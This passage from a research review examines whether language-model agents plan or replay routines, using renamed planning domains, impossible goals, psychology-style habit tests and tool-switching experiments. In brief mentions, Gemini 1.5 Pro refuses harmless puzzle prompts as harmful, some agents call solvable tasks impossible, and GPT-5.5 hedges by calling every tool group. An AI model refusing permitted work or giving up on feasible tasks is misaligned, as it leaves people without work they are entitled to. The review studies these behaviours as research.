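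Gemini 3.1 Pro could compensate for the missing cues, but it wrote far more reasoning for renamed tasks than for plain ones. It sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, the pieces of words that language models read and write. Even with plain names, the language models needed far more computing resources than the planners. The planners ran on a single processor core and typically took seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 requires more than 1,000 GiB of memory on graphics processors. Corrêa and colleagues put the difference in energy and time at several orders of magnitude. A classical planner is therefore usually the better tool for a task that already has a PDDL description.

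### Recognising a disguised domain

A model might recognise a renamed domain from its rules and recall how to solve it, just as a person who knows chess would probably recognise it from a list of the legal moves, even if every piece had a made-up name. Corrêa and colleagues looked for such recognition in Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning. The model consistently identified four of the eight renamed domains and never identified the other four. Among those it identified was Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, which it recognised from the grid and the way objects moved.

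| Domain | What the agent does | Recognised when renamed | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro, plain | Gemini 3.1 Pro, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearranges blocks | Yes | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Floortile | Paints floor tiles in a pattern | Yes | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Sokoban | Pushes boxes onto goal squares | Yes | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Transport | Delivers packages by vehicle | Yes | 33 | 30 | 34 |
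| Childsnack | Makes and serves sandwiches | No | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Miconic | Takes passengers to their floors | No | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | Collects samples and images on a planet | No | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Spanner | Collects spanners and tightens nuts | No | 30 | 45 | 44 |

With renamed problems, Gemini lost seven tasks in the four domains it did not identify (4, 1, 1 and 1), the same as its net loss in the four it did identify. If its score depended on recognizing the domains, it should have dropped sharply in the unidentified ones. This result supports the researchers' conclusion that recall of known domains cannot fully explain the model's ability.

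The results of the other models suggest that recognition may still have mattered. Adding up the domains in each group gives these totals:

| Tasks solved, plain → renamed | Four domains Gemini recognised | Four domains it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 → 97 | 141 → 134 |
| GPT-5 | 73 → 43 | 132 → 109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 → 12 | 107 → 81 |

GPT-5 lost 41% of its successes in the first group and 17% in the second, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 76% and 24%. These models may have learned a lot about famous domains such as Blocksworld and Sokoban, and been unable to use that knowledge once the names were gone. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which recognised the renamed domains, would still have been able to use it. But in Sokoban and Floortile, a careless early move can also make the goal unreachable, so any added difficulty might cause more failures there. To decide between these explanations, researchers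 would need to know whether GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 recognised the domains too.

The evidence from the unrecognised group is limited because a model can use what it knows about a domain without naming it in its written reasoning. The absence of the word "Spanner" from Gemini's reasoning makes recall less likely but does not rule it out.

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) changes more than the names. It recasts Blocksworld as an abstract problem that has the same underlying structure but involves rewriting a graph (a set of points joined by links). Gemini 3 Pro still consistently found plans close to the shortest. The routine of unstacking everything is unlikely to explain this result, because it usually takes more steps than the plans the model found.

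### Whether renaming adds a different difficulty

A model could fail a renamed task for reasons that have little to do with planning. It has to keep track of what each strange name stands for, copy long random strings without error and ignore the everyday meaning of misleading words. A person might also struggle to plan with "feast" and "succumb". In the companion study to PlanBench, 39 of 50 people solved a plain Blocksworld task, but Valmeekam and colleagues did not test anyone on a renamed one, so it is hard to tell how much of GPT-4's drop in performance a competent human planner would share.

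Some failures clearly had other causes. Valmeekam and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the Mystery Blocksworld prompts, saying that a response would be harmful. Words such as "attack" and "pain" presumably triggered the refusals. These were not planning failures, and the researchers left the model's score blank.

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced a growing share of the action and property names in 40 Blocksworld tasks with meaningless ones. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, solved 67.5% of the tasks with no names changed, 62.5% with a quarter changed, 47.5% with half, 37.5% with three quarters and 40% with all of them. The tasks were otherwise identical, so harder planning problems cannot explain the overall fall, though 40 tasks are too few to make much of each step. The model always attempted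 a plan, and its additional failures were actions whose preconditions were not met and actions written incorrectly. The unmet preconditions suggest that the model lost track of the state or never worked it out, while the incorrectly written actions may be only copying mistakes.

The effect of renaming also depends on the names chosen. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) tested models on 35 games described by formal rules, asking them to work out a game's state several steps ahead. New names lowered scores only mildly, with dictionary words lowering them the most and random strings the least. This is probably because a dictionary word brings a meaning that conflicts with the rules, while a random string is a distinct label that is hard to confuse with another.

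Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, compared random English words with names chosen specifically to cause failures. The table gives the share of tasks that two reasoning models solved when they had to write the whole plan at once:

| Model and task | Plain names | Random words | Names chosen to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, Blocksworld | 89% | 56% | 33% |
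| DeepSeek-R1, fetch a key and unlock a door | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| o4-mini, Blocksworld | 92% | 44% | 40% |
| o4-mini, fetch a key and unlock a door | 93% | 57% | 16% |

Fetching a key and opening a door is a very easy planning problem, and it was equally easy under all three sets of names. The fall from 83% to 14% therefore shows how badly names can disrupt a model, but it is little evidence of how hard a planning problem the model can solve.

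In another experiment, Obadinma and Zhu asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out from the rules what each misleading name stood for. On a simple task of walking to a particular object, it recovered most of the meanings, including those of names that had made it fail. When the researchers rewrote the task with the model's own translations, it planned well again. So DeepSeek-R1 could work out what the actions did, but often failed to do so while planning. But the translations also brought back the familiar words, so this result does not show that the model can plan without them.

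Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 a key that translated Mystery Blocksworld back into plain Blocksworld, but it still solved only 10% of the tasks. If the strange names had been the only obstacle, the key should have brought GPT-4 close to its score of about 35% on plain Blocksworld. Either GPT-4 could not combine translating with planning, or its score on plain Blocksworld depended on seeing the task in a familiar form.

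A drop after renaming is harder to interpret than a score that holds up, because it combines the loss of helpful cues with the extra work of handling strange names. It can therefore exaggerate how much a model relied on recall. A model that keeps its score has solved the problems without the cues and despite the extra work. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 231 renamed tasks is thus better evidence that it can work from the rules than DeepSeek-R1's score of 93 is that DeepSeek-R1 cannot.

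### Routines that survive renaming

A high score on renamed tasks does not show that a model searches for its plans, because many planning domains have a general routine that solves every task, and some are very repetitive. In Spanner, an agent can collect every spanner on its way and then tighten the nuts. In Childsnack, it can make suitable sandwiches and serve them to one child after another. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models did particularly well in domains like these.

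Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the planners depends on them. It solved 89 of the 90 plain tasks in Spanner and Childsnack, compared with 53 for Scorpion Maidu. Without these two domains, the totals look different:

| Solver | All eight domains (of 360) | Without Spanner and Childsnack (of 270) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, plain | 245 | 156 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, renamed | 231 | 147 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 181 |
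| LAMA | 204 | 171 |
| DecStar | 227 | 158 |

In the other six domains, Gemini solved fewer tasks than any of the three planners, although it stayed close to DecStar. It was furthest behind in Rovers, where several vehicles have to divide the work. It solved 16 of those tasks, about half as many as Scorpion Maidu. Still, Gemini solved 147 tasks with random names in the less repetitive domains, a far stronger result than any GPT-4 achieved on problems with five blocks.

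Routines can score nearly as well as a planner. *GenePlan* (2026) used language models to write and improve generalised plans, which are programs that each produce plans for a whole domain. The score for each solved task is the cost of the best known plan divided by the cost of the plan found, so a perfect score is 1. Unsolved tasks score 0. The programs averaged 0.91, while the planner Fast Downward averaged 0.93 with half an hour per task. A model that had learned or worked out such routines could do well on many planning benchmarks without searching through possible plans for each task.

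Whether using such a routine counts as replay depends on where the routine came from. If Gemini worked out from the renamed rules that it should collect all the spanners first, it was planning, because it used the transition model. If it matched the task to a routine from training, it replayed that routine with the new names substituted. Both would give the same plan and the same score, because obfuscation leaves every rule unchanged. Collecting all the spanners first works whatever they are called, but it would fail if the agent could carry only two at a time.

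## Tests in which the agent must act step by step or recognise an impossible goal

Renamed planning tasks still require a finished plan, which the model can revise repeatedly before submitting it. An agent acting step by step can see the result of each action before choosing the next, but it may not be able to undo an action. Writing a plan tests whether a model can predict every state along the way, and acting also tests whether the agent checks what it needs to know before doing something it may be unable to reverse.

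Impossible goals make either test sharper, because a learned routine contains nothing that would stop it when the goal is out of reach.

### Fifty tasks with a hidden formal model

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues combined these tests in a study from October 2026. Their 50 tasks come from five domains: Blocksworld, Logistics, Gripper (a robot carries balls between rooms), and two new ones, assigning web traffic to servers and assigning patients to hospital beds. The models read each task in ordinary English, and the researchers checked every action against a PDDL description that the models never saw. Ten of the tasks have no valid plan.

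In one task, two servers can each carry three batches of traffic. Batch 1 is on server 1, batch 2 is on server 2, and batch 3 is waiting. The goal is to have all three on server 1 and to switch off server 2, which is allowed only once it is empty. The shortest plan has four actions: take batch 2 off server 2, put it on server 1, put batch 3 there too, and switch off server 2. The researchers made some of these tasks impossible by giving a server less capacity than it needed. If server 1 could carry only two batches, an agent following the same plan would meet no obstacle until it tried to add batch 3.

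In the offline half of the study, a model received the full task description and returned either a complete plan or the word "unsolvable". In the online half, an agent used tools to read the task, list the rules, check the current state or take one action at a time. It finished by declaring the goal either reached or impossible. A single illegal action, such as switching off a server that still carried traffic, ended the episode in failure.

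The four models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite. All were old by late 2026, and GPT-4o-mini and Flash-Lite were the cheaper, weaker of each pair. None is a reasoning model, because the researchers wanted to test prompting methods that others had designed for ordinary models. Each model attempted every task nine times, once with each of six offline prompting strategies and three online agent architectures, for a total of 1,800 episodes.

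| Solvable tasks solved (of 40) | Offline, plain request | Offline, best strategy | Online, best architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23 | 31 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18 | 26 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 11 | 3 |

The best offline result was 78% and the best online result was 40%. Every model did worse as an agent than when it only wrote a plan.

More elaborate methods helped little. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step raised its total from 23 to 31, but even this gain could be chance, given only 40 tasks and so many comparisons. Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and rewrites its own plan, used about five times as many tokens as a plain request. Tree of Thoughts, in which the model proposes and scores several continuations at each stage, used about 22 times as many and solved fewer tasks for three of the four models. In the online tests,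 adding written lessons after errors, or a second copy of the model to review each action, never solved more tasks than the basic ReAct loop alone.

### Why acting should be no harder than planning

One might expect lower scores online because acting is harder. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that in their setting it is not, as long as the agent has enough tool calls. Take any offline planner and build an agent around it as follows:

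1. The agent makes four calls to read the task overview, the objects, the rules and the current state. Together these contain everything in the offline description.
2. It runs the offline planner on that description, without touching the environment.
3. It carries out the resulting plan one action at a time, then declares that it has finished. If the planner's answer was "unsolvable", it declares that instead.

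The environment has no randomness and nothing else changes it, so each action leads to the same state as in the offline check. An agent that follows a valid offline plan of T actions therefore succeeds, using T + 5 calls. The call limit was three times the length of the shortest plan, with a minimum of 20, which was enough for every successful offline plan observed. GPT-4o with step-by-step prompting could therefore have solved the same 31 tasks online as it did offline, but as an agent it solved 16.

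So the shortfall lies in the agent, but the agent includes its harness as well as the model. In the server example, the goal in the offline description was for all three batches to end up on server 1. In the online overview, it was for traffic to be "consolidated onto one server if possible", with server 2 off. The two wordings amount to the same goal, but the second leaves more for the model to work out. The proof also depends on a predictable world. On a website where prices change while the agent is reading, a plan made in advance can fail even if the agent planned well.

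Choosing one step at a time is not inherently difficult for language models either. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models both for a whole plan and for the next steps after a partial record of a task. All 12 scored higher on the next steps. GPT-4o scored 57.6% for next steps and 19.5% for whole plans, and GPT-5 scored 77.4% and 74.5%. But the models continued from a record someone else had prepared, and another language model graded them against a reference solution. An agent acting for itself must continue from its own earlier choices, including the bad ones.

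### Acting without looking

Looking and acting were separate tools, so Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues could count how often agents checked the current state between actions. Agents checked before only 7.3% of actions, and in 58% of the episodes in which an agent acted at all, it never checked, even though the agents had been advised to check when unsure and warned that one invalid move would end the episode. Illegal actions ended 84% of the failed episodes on solvable tasks.

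A low rate of looking is not a fault in itself. In the server example, GPT-4o succeeded after looking at the state before only one of its four actions. It looked once, wrote out its whole plan and then carried it out without looking again. Looking matters when the agent's idea of the state is wrong, and the many illegal actions suggest that this was often the case.

There are at least three possible explanations: the strict penalty, poor habits with tools, and replay. The penalty cannot explain why agents did worse than offline planners, because one illegal action also ruined an offline plan. But it did take away an advantage that agents usually have, the chance to learn from a rejected action.

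Poor habits partly explain the agents' weaker results, since checking the state would have shown them that most of their illegal actions were not allowed. But the offline planners could not check the state at all, and they did better. The researchers think a more likely cause is that agents commit to one action at a time before they have a complete plan.

Familiarity with a domain does not explain the agents' offline scores. If the agents had been replaying plans they remembered from well-known domains, they should have done worst in the two new ones, servers and hospitals. The server domain was the easiest of the five, with 56% of attempts successful, and the hospital domain was the hardest, with 28%. Blocksworld and Logistics, which appear in many textbooks and papers, were both at 30%. The agents might still have been replaying something more general, by choosing whatever kind of action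 usually comes next. They might also have been trying to plan and losing track of the state.

Showing the agent the current state before every action could help separate these last two possibilities. It should help an agent that plans from a faulty memory much more than one that pays little attention to the state. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some related evidence from 17 models, most of them newer. In some of its tasks, a reason to stop appeared only in the result of a tool call. In 74% of the cases where agents failed to stop, they had already received that result, so looking more often would not have been enough.

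### A simulator that allows retries

Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, removed the strict penalty. Their program, PyPDDLEngine, lets a language model list the legal actions, carry one out, see the resulting state and return to the start at any point. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, on 102 Blocksworld tasks from the International Planning Competition, with a limit of 180 seconds per task.

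| Method | Solved (of 102) | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward, a classical planner | 87 (85.3%) | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, acting step by step | 68 (66.7%) | 254,796 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, writing whole plans | 65 (63.7%) | 44,705 |

Acting step by step solved three more tasks than writing whole plans, at 5.7 times the cost per solution. Each method ran only once on each task, so a difference of three could easily be luck. The model that wrote whole plans was also helped by retries. Whenever a plan failed the check, the model started afresh, without being told what was wrong, until time ran out. It typically needed two attempts on the tasks it solved.

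Göbel and colleagues think feedback helped the agent little because it showed only that an action was legal, not whether the agent was any closer to the goal. A failing test gives a coding agent more information, since it often shows what is wrong. The time limit may have mattered too, because the agent needs a separate tool call for each step and some of these tasks take well over a hundred steps.

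The researchers also suspect that Haiku was recalling solutions. On the 49 tasks that every method solved, its plans were often shorter than those of a version of Fast Downward that uses its remaining time to shorten its plans. Acting step by step did not shorten Haiku's plans further. They argue that a model working out a solution would sometimes find a clumsy plan and improve it, whereas Haiku tended to produce a good plan or none.

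Recall is possible because the competition tasks have been public for years, but a good routine would produce the same pattern. Gupta and Nau's simple method moves blocks straight to their final places whenever it can. It also produces short plans, and it works on tasks no one has seen. Göbel and colleagues agree that confirming recall would require tests in less familiar domains.

### Recognising an impossible goal

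In the study with hidden formal models, only 32 of 360 attempts at impossible tasks ended with the correct verdict. More than a third of these successes came from one Gripper task, in which the robot starts with neither gripper free and so can never pick up a ball. The models almost always tried something, whether or not the task was solvable. They called a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts, so they were not simply confusing the two kinds of task.

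Reasoning models do better, at least on small tasks. In their study of o1-preview, Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 Blocksworld tasks impossible by adding one contradictory requirement to each goal. *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (Jobs, Vieira da Silva and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent built on OpenAI's later reasoning model, o3.

| System | Impossible tasks recognised | Solvable tasks called impossible |
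|---|---|---|
| Four non-reasoning models, all methods | 32 of 360 attempts | 1 of 1,440 attempts |
| o1-preview, plain names | 27 of 100 | 0% of 600 |
| o1-preview, random names | 16 of 100 | 11.5% of 600 |
| o3 with a plan-checking tool | 10 of 10 | Some |

Although o1-preview had solved 97.8% of the ordinary tasks, it wrote a full plan for 54 of the 100 impossible ones and returned an empty plan without explanation for another 19. Careful reading, without any search, is enough to see that a goal is impossible if it places A on B and also B on A. We would expect a routine that deals with one requirement after another to write a plan for such a goal.

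The o3 agent had a tool that checked a proposed plan and reported the first illegal step and the rule it broke. The agent tried an average of 1.8 plans before giving its verdict on an impossible task. This result shows what a stronger model can do with a good checker, but it comes from ten tasks with one attempt each. The agent also called some solvable tasks impossible when the rules limited which blocks could be stacked on which others.

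False alarms like these are a reason to be careful with the measure. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up on six tasks in PyPDDLEngine because it judged them unsolvable, but it solved four of them when it wrote whole plans. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that newer models, including GPT-5.2, similarly declared problems infeasible more often when the problems were larger and harder. Most of these models stopped recognising infeasible problems when the prompt no longer offered an explicit way to answer that there was no solution. An agent can therefore correctly call a task impossible merely because it looks difficult.

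Models can also be trained directly to recognise unsolvable problems. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) reports that a small model detected over 85% of them after training on examples with deliberately inserted contradictions. This is useful in practice, but the model may have learned what contradictions look like rather than how to work out whether a solution exists.

### Newer models and matched pairs

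Liu and colleagues test agents on pairs of tasks so that they can't do well by always acting or always refusing. Each of the 263 pairs has one version the agent should carry out and a nearly identical one in which it should stop or ask a question. The agent must handle both correctly, so random guessing succeeds on at most a quarter of pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, succeeding on 59.5% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 59.4% and GPT-5.5 on 52.5%.

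These averages cover very different reasons for stopping. Gemini 3.1 Pro handled 96.7% of pairs correctly when a necessary tool was missing, but 36.7% when two sources contradicted each other. Many of the tasks are unwise or unclear rather than impossible, so a low average is not evidence that a model cannot recognise an impossible goal.

Removing a tool that a task requires comes closer to setting an impossible planning task. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran three strong models on existing tasks, found the tools that all their successful runs had used, and removed them. The tested models then had to judge whether each task was feasible before starting. GPT-5.5 wrongly went ahead in 23.5% of cases, and the small open model Qwen3.5-9B in 73.9%. Some of these tasks may still have been feasible, since human checkers confirmed that only about 94% of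 a sample were infeasible. A few models gave the correct answer without the tools needed to find it. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the public datasets, and it is hard to explain unless the models had memorised some answers.

Instructions can also change how readily an agent acts. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on reports of bugs that someone had already fixed. GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone in 60.5% of cases. Telling it to reproduce the bug first lowered this to 47.5%, but adding that it could leave the code alone if nothing was wrong raised it to 88.5%. The same instruction made the agent more likely to do nothing without making it better at judging when that was right. When the bug was only partly fixed, the agent wrongly made no change in 93.6% of cases, up from 77.3%.

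It is not yet known how well the strongest models of late 2026 plan while acting. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the best classical planner on renamed tasks when Corrêa and colleagues asked it for whole plans. By the argument above, an agent built on it could do at least as well in a fully visible and predictable environment if it works out its plan before it acts. The low online scores of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash do not show whether it would do so.

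## Tests that change the goal, the rules or the cues

Psychologists had to tell planning from habit long before there were AI agents. A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it expects and wants the food, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger the press. The pressing looks the same either way, so experimenters change something that matters only if the rat is pressing to get the food, and watch whether the pressing changes.

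Several recent studies apply this method to AI agents. They change the agent's goal, how its environment responds or which cues it sees, while keeping the rest of the task as similar as possible.

### Making the reward worthless

In outcome devaluation, the experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food pellets, then devalues the pellets, for example by making the rat ill after it eats them. The experimenter then returns the lever but withholds the pellets, so the rat gets no new evidence about what pressing leads to. A goal-directed rat stops pressing because it expects the lever to bring food it no longer wants, while a habitual rat keeps pressing. Rats tend to stop after moderate training and continue after long training.

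*Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* describes a standard account of how habits differ from planning. A habit stores the average reward that each action has brought, and changes only when the animal experiences the consequences again. A planner uses a model of what each action leads to, so it can respond at once when an outcome loses its value. Replay in an AI agent resembles a habit, except that the agent stores a whole sequence of actions.

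However, a rat that keeps pressing may still be planning. Garrett, Allan and Daw (2023), in *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice*, showed this with a simulated agent that only planned. The agent grouped its experiences into situations and learned a separate transition model for each. After 30 training trials, it usually assigned the illness to the same situation as the lever, so it learned that pellets were now bad and pressed less. After 60 trials of good pellets, the illness was more surprising, so the agent often assigned it to a new situation and left its model of the old one unchanged. When the lever came back, it pressed about as much as agents whose pellets had never led to illness.

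The same agent refused pellets when no lever was present, because this test resembled the situation in which it had become ill. Psychologists had taken it as a sign of habit when an animal refused the food but still pressed the lever for it. Garrett and his co-authors note that their own explanation works less well for other versions of the test, such as feeding the rat until it is full, because the rat is still full when the lever returns.

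A language-model agent could make a similar mistake. Suppose it reads early in a session that nobody needs the weekly sales report any more, and later receives a routine request to update the sales figures. If it prepares the report anyway, it may be following a routine, or it may have misread the notice as referring to a different report.

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, describe how to run a devaluation test on a language-model agent, though they have not yet done so. Researchers would reward the agent for certain responses, training one copy briefly and an identical copy for much longer. They would then make the reward worthless, with or without telling the agent, and test both copies without feedback. If only the copy with more training kept responding, this would suggest a habit. But language models are trained on text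 about habits, so the agent might keep responding because that text makes it the expected result. To check this, they propose describing the reward training to a copy that has not had it and seeing whether it behaves the same way. A failure to produce habits would not be surprising, because all five attempts they cite to create habits in healthy people through long training were unsuccessful.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a related experiment on seven models. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports or translations under pairs of prompts that differed only in what would happen if the work succeeded, such as whose lives it would save. Judges who could not see these consequences compared the results. The models did not do better work for the outcomes they preferred. Their work was insensitive to the value of the outcome, but this is weak evidence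 of replay, because the best way to write an essay is much the same whatever follows from it. A devaluation test is informative only if the change in value changes which action is best.

### The two-step task

In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a task that separates the two kinds of choice repeatedly within one session. In a version with spaceships, the player picks ship X or ship Y. X flies to the red planet 70% of the time and to the blue planet 30% of the time, and Y does the reverse. On each planet, the player chooses between two options that sometimes yield treasure, then returns to the start.

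Suppose the player takes X, lands on the blue planet, which is rare for X, and finds treasure. A model-free player, which stores only how well each choice has paid, becomes more likely to take X again. A model-based player, which uses the flight probabilities, reasons that the treasure was on the blue planet and that Y goes there more often. If it now expects 0.8 treasures per visit to the blue planet and 0.4 per visit to the red one, the ships are worth:

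X: 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.52

Y: 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.68

The model-based player therefore switches to Y. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) describes switching after a rare transition leads to a reward as characteristic of model-based choice. If X had landed on the red planet as usual and treasure had been found there, both players would have had reason to take X again, so only the rare flights distinguish them.

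Daw and colleagues found that people's choices show both influences. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* reports that, among 95 people, those who made more model-based choices were also more sensitive to devaluation, so the two tests seem to measure partly the same thing. Both tests could also underestimate planning. Garrett and colleagues point out that a planner could look less model-based than it is if it treats rare transitions as a separate situation.

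In an early study of language models, Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 a text version of the task. According to Schulz and Scheuber, its choices showed signs of planning with a model of which actions led to which outcomes. *CogBench* (2024) later used the same method in a set of psychological tests, running each model through 100 simulated games of 20 rounds. A 20-round game has only about six rare flights, so a single game provides little evidence. More importantly, a model could pass without calculating anything, by following a simple rule such as "after a rare flight that pays, change ships".

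*Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, by Momennejad and colleagues (2023), tested eight models, including GPT-4, on harder tasks. The prompts, adapted from experiments on people, described places and the connections between them, and some then changed a reward or a connection. The models solved some of the simpler layouts, but on others they invented connections or went in loops. The researchers concluded that the models had no general ability to plan without further training. All eight came out before the first reasoning models, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but they suggest that GPT-3's performance on the two-step task was weak evidence of planning, since GPT-4, a stronger model, still had trouble finding routes.

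### A key with no door

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a reasoning model with changed layouts and misleading cues. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and had it move to a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. For each combination of size and wall density, the agent made ten attempts on each of ten grids. The researchers checked whether each step lay on a shortest route.

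Every step did in open grids, but only 66.6% did in mazes. A planner that loses track of long routes would show this pattern, but so would a routine that always steps towards the goal, which never fails in an open grid and often fails where there are walls.

The researchers also reflected, rotated or transposed each grid, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes leave the task equally difficult, but they would disrupt an agent that had memorised certain layouts or preferred certain directions. None made a statistically significant difference. This is evidence against memorised routes, but an agent that simply steps towards the goal would also do just as well on a mirrored grid.

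Next they added a key, which the agent picked up automatically by walking onto its square:

| Room | Use of the key | Runs that reached the goal | Runs in which the agent took the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked door in front of the goal | Opens the door | 100% | 100% |
| No door | None | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equally short paths, with the key on one | None | 71.4% | 67.3% |

The agent handled the locked door almost perfectly. Without a door, about 3% of its steps were off a shortest route, and three quarters of those went towards the key. That is a modest bias, since many random steps would also bring the agent closer to the key. The room with two paths gives stronger evidence of a bias, because the agent took the key in two thirds of runs, while an agent indifferent to the key would probably take it in about half. When the researchers removed the key from this room, the agent reached the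 goal slightly more often, in 75.5% of runs, but a difference this small could be due to chance.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. This association could draw the agent to a useless key in at least two ways. The agent might replay a routine, "fetch the key, then go to the goal", because the room resembles others where this works. Or it might plan from a mistaken belief, for example that the key earns a bonus. The system prompt explained the symbols for the key and the door, which may have encouraged such a belief. The agent took the key in only 17% of runs, so it did not replay the routine every time it saw a key, but it may have done so sometimes.

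Researchers could test this by telling the agent that the key does nothing and checking that it has understood. If a mistaken belief caused the detours, they should then stop. If they stop only when the researchers call the object a pebble, the cause is more likely to be a routine triggered by keys.

### What the agent's internal map contained

Arghal and colleagues also looked for a map of the grid inside the model. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict a particular fact from a model's internal activity, to identify what was in each square. The best kind of probe was right about 70% of the time. It often missed walls, but even on the largest grids it placed the agent and the goal, on average, within two squares of their true positions. Probe accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after the model had written out its reasoning.

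An agent with an inaccurate map of the grid may take wrong steps that are correct on its map. On average, 57.9% of the agent's wrong steps were correct on the map that the probe recovered. The researchers take this as a sign that many errors came from an inaccurate map rather than from a failure to pursue the goal. This is plausible, but the evidence is not strong. Overall, the recovered map accounted for fewer of the agent's steps (82.5%) than the real grid did (about 87%). With only four possible directions, some wrong steps will also be correct on an inaccurate map by chance. When the researchers edited the activity at single layers where the probes could read the map, the agent's choices did not change, so it may not use the map in that form.

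Another probe predicted the agent's next ten steps all at once from the network's activity before the agent wrote any reasoning. It got the first five steps right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. This hints at latent planning, in which a network represents a later output before producing it. But random guessing is a weak baseline, because routes often continue in the same direction for several steps.

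The probes cannot explain the attraction to the key. Their categories were the agent, the goal, walls, open floor and the padding around smaller grids, so they did not measure whether the network represented the key or treated it as useful.

### Whether actions follow the stated situation

In a test with fewer possible actions, researchers can specify which information should decide the choice. In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, Jia (2026) had models read a description of a situation and answer with one of six codes, such as "option A", "veto" or "defer". One field in the description determined the right answer. Jia changed this field to see whether the answer changed with it, and changed irrelevant details to see whether the answer stayed the same.

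The models depended heavily on the deciding field. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, chose correctly 99.8% of the time with the field and 3.7% without it. In another experiment with 1,440 answers, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3-Max scored 100% with either the full description or the deciding field alone, but 3.3% with only the surface details. So these models were not just choosing whichever action was usually right.

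But the models did not need to plan, either. In the version with only the deciding field, that field contained the code for the correct action, so a model could score 100% by copying it. Consistent with this, when Jia supplied a field from a different event, GPT-5.4 mini followed it 95.8% of the time and Qwen3-Max 53.3% of the time. A test of planning would need a field that states a fact, such as "the server is full", and leaves the model to work out which action that fact rules out.

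The measure may still be useful in practice. Jia gave six models 300 software bug reports and tried to predict when a model would name the right file among its first three guesses without breaking a constraint. Adding a score for how closely the model's choices followed the relevant information improved the predictions. The chance that they ranked a random success above a random failure rose from 87.3% to 93.5%.

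### When a tool stops working

An agent may also have to discover a change for itself. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person learns to sort cards by a rule, which the experimenter then changes without warning. Continuing to use the old rule is a perseverative error. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that a language model made more perseverative errors than other errors in every version of this test.

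Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, adapted the idea to agents with tools. The agent schedules meetings over 90 turns and has three groups of interchangeable tools for finding a free time. Only one group works at any moment, and calls to the others fail without explanation. Group A works for the first 15 turns, then group B. After turn 40, Ye continues the session in separate copies. In one, B goes on working, and in another, group C replaces it. A turn counts as complete if the agent calls at least one working tool, uses the supporting tools the task requires and takes no forbidden action. Each model went through 16 sessions:

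| Model | Turns completed, B still works | Turns completed, C replaces B | Sessions in which the agent had settled on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% | 2 of 16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 66% | 12 of 16 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 60% | 2 of 16 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% | 10 of 16 |

All four models did worse after the change, but only an agent that had settled on B can show a habit of using it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had usually settled on B, and when they failed to call a working tool after the change, they almost always went back to it, as an agent replaying a routine would. MiMo-V2.5 had rarely settled on any group, so Ye attributes its failures to difficulty forming a routine rather than leaving one. GPT-5.5 did well mainly by hedging. In about half the turns after the change, it called tools from all three groups, which completes the task without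 working out which group is reliable.

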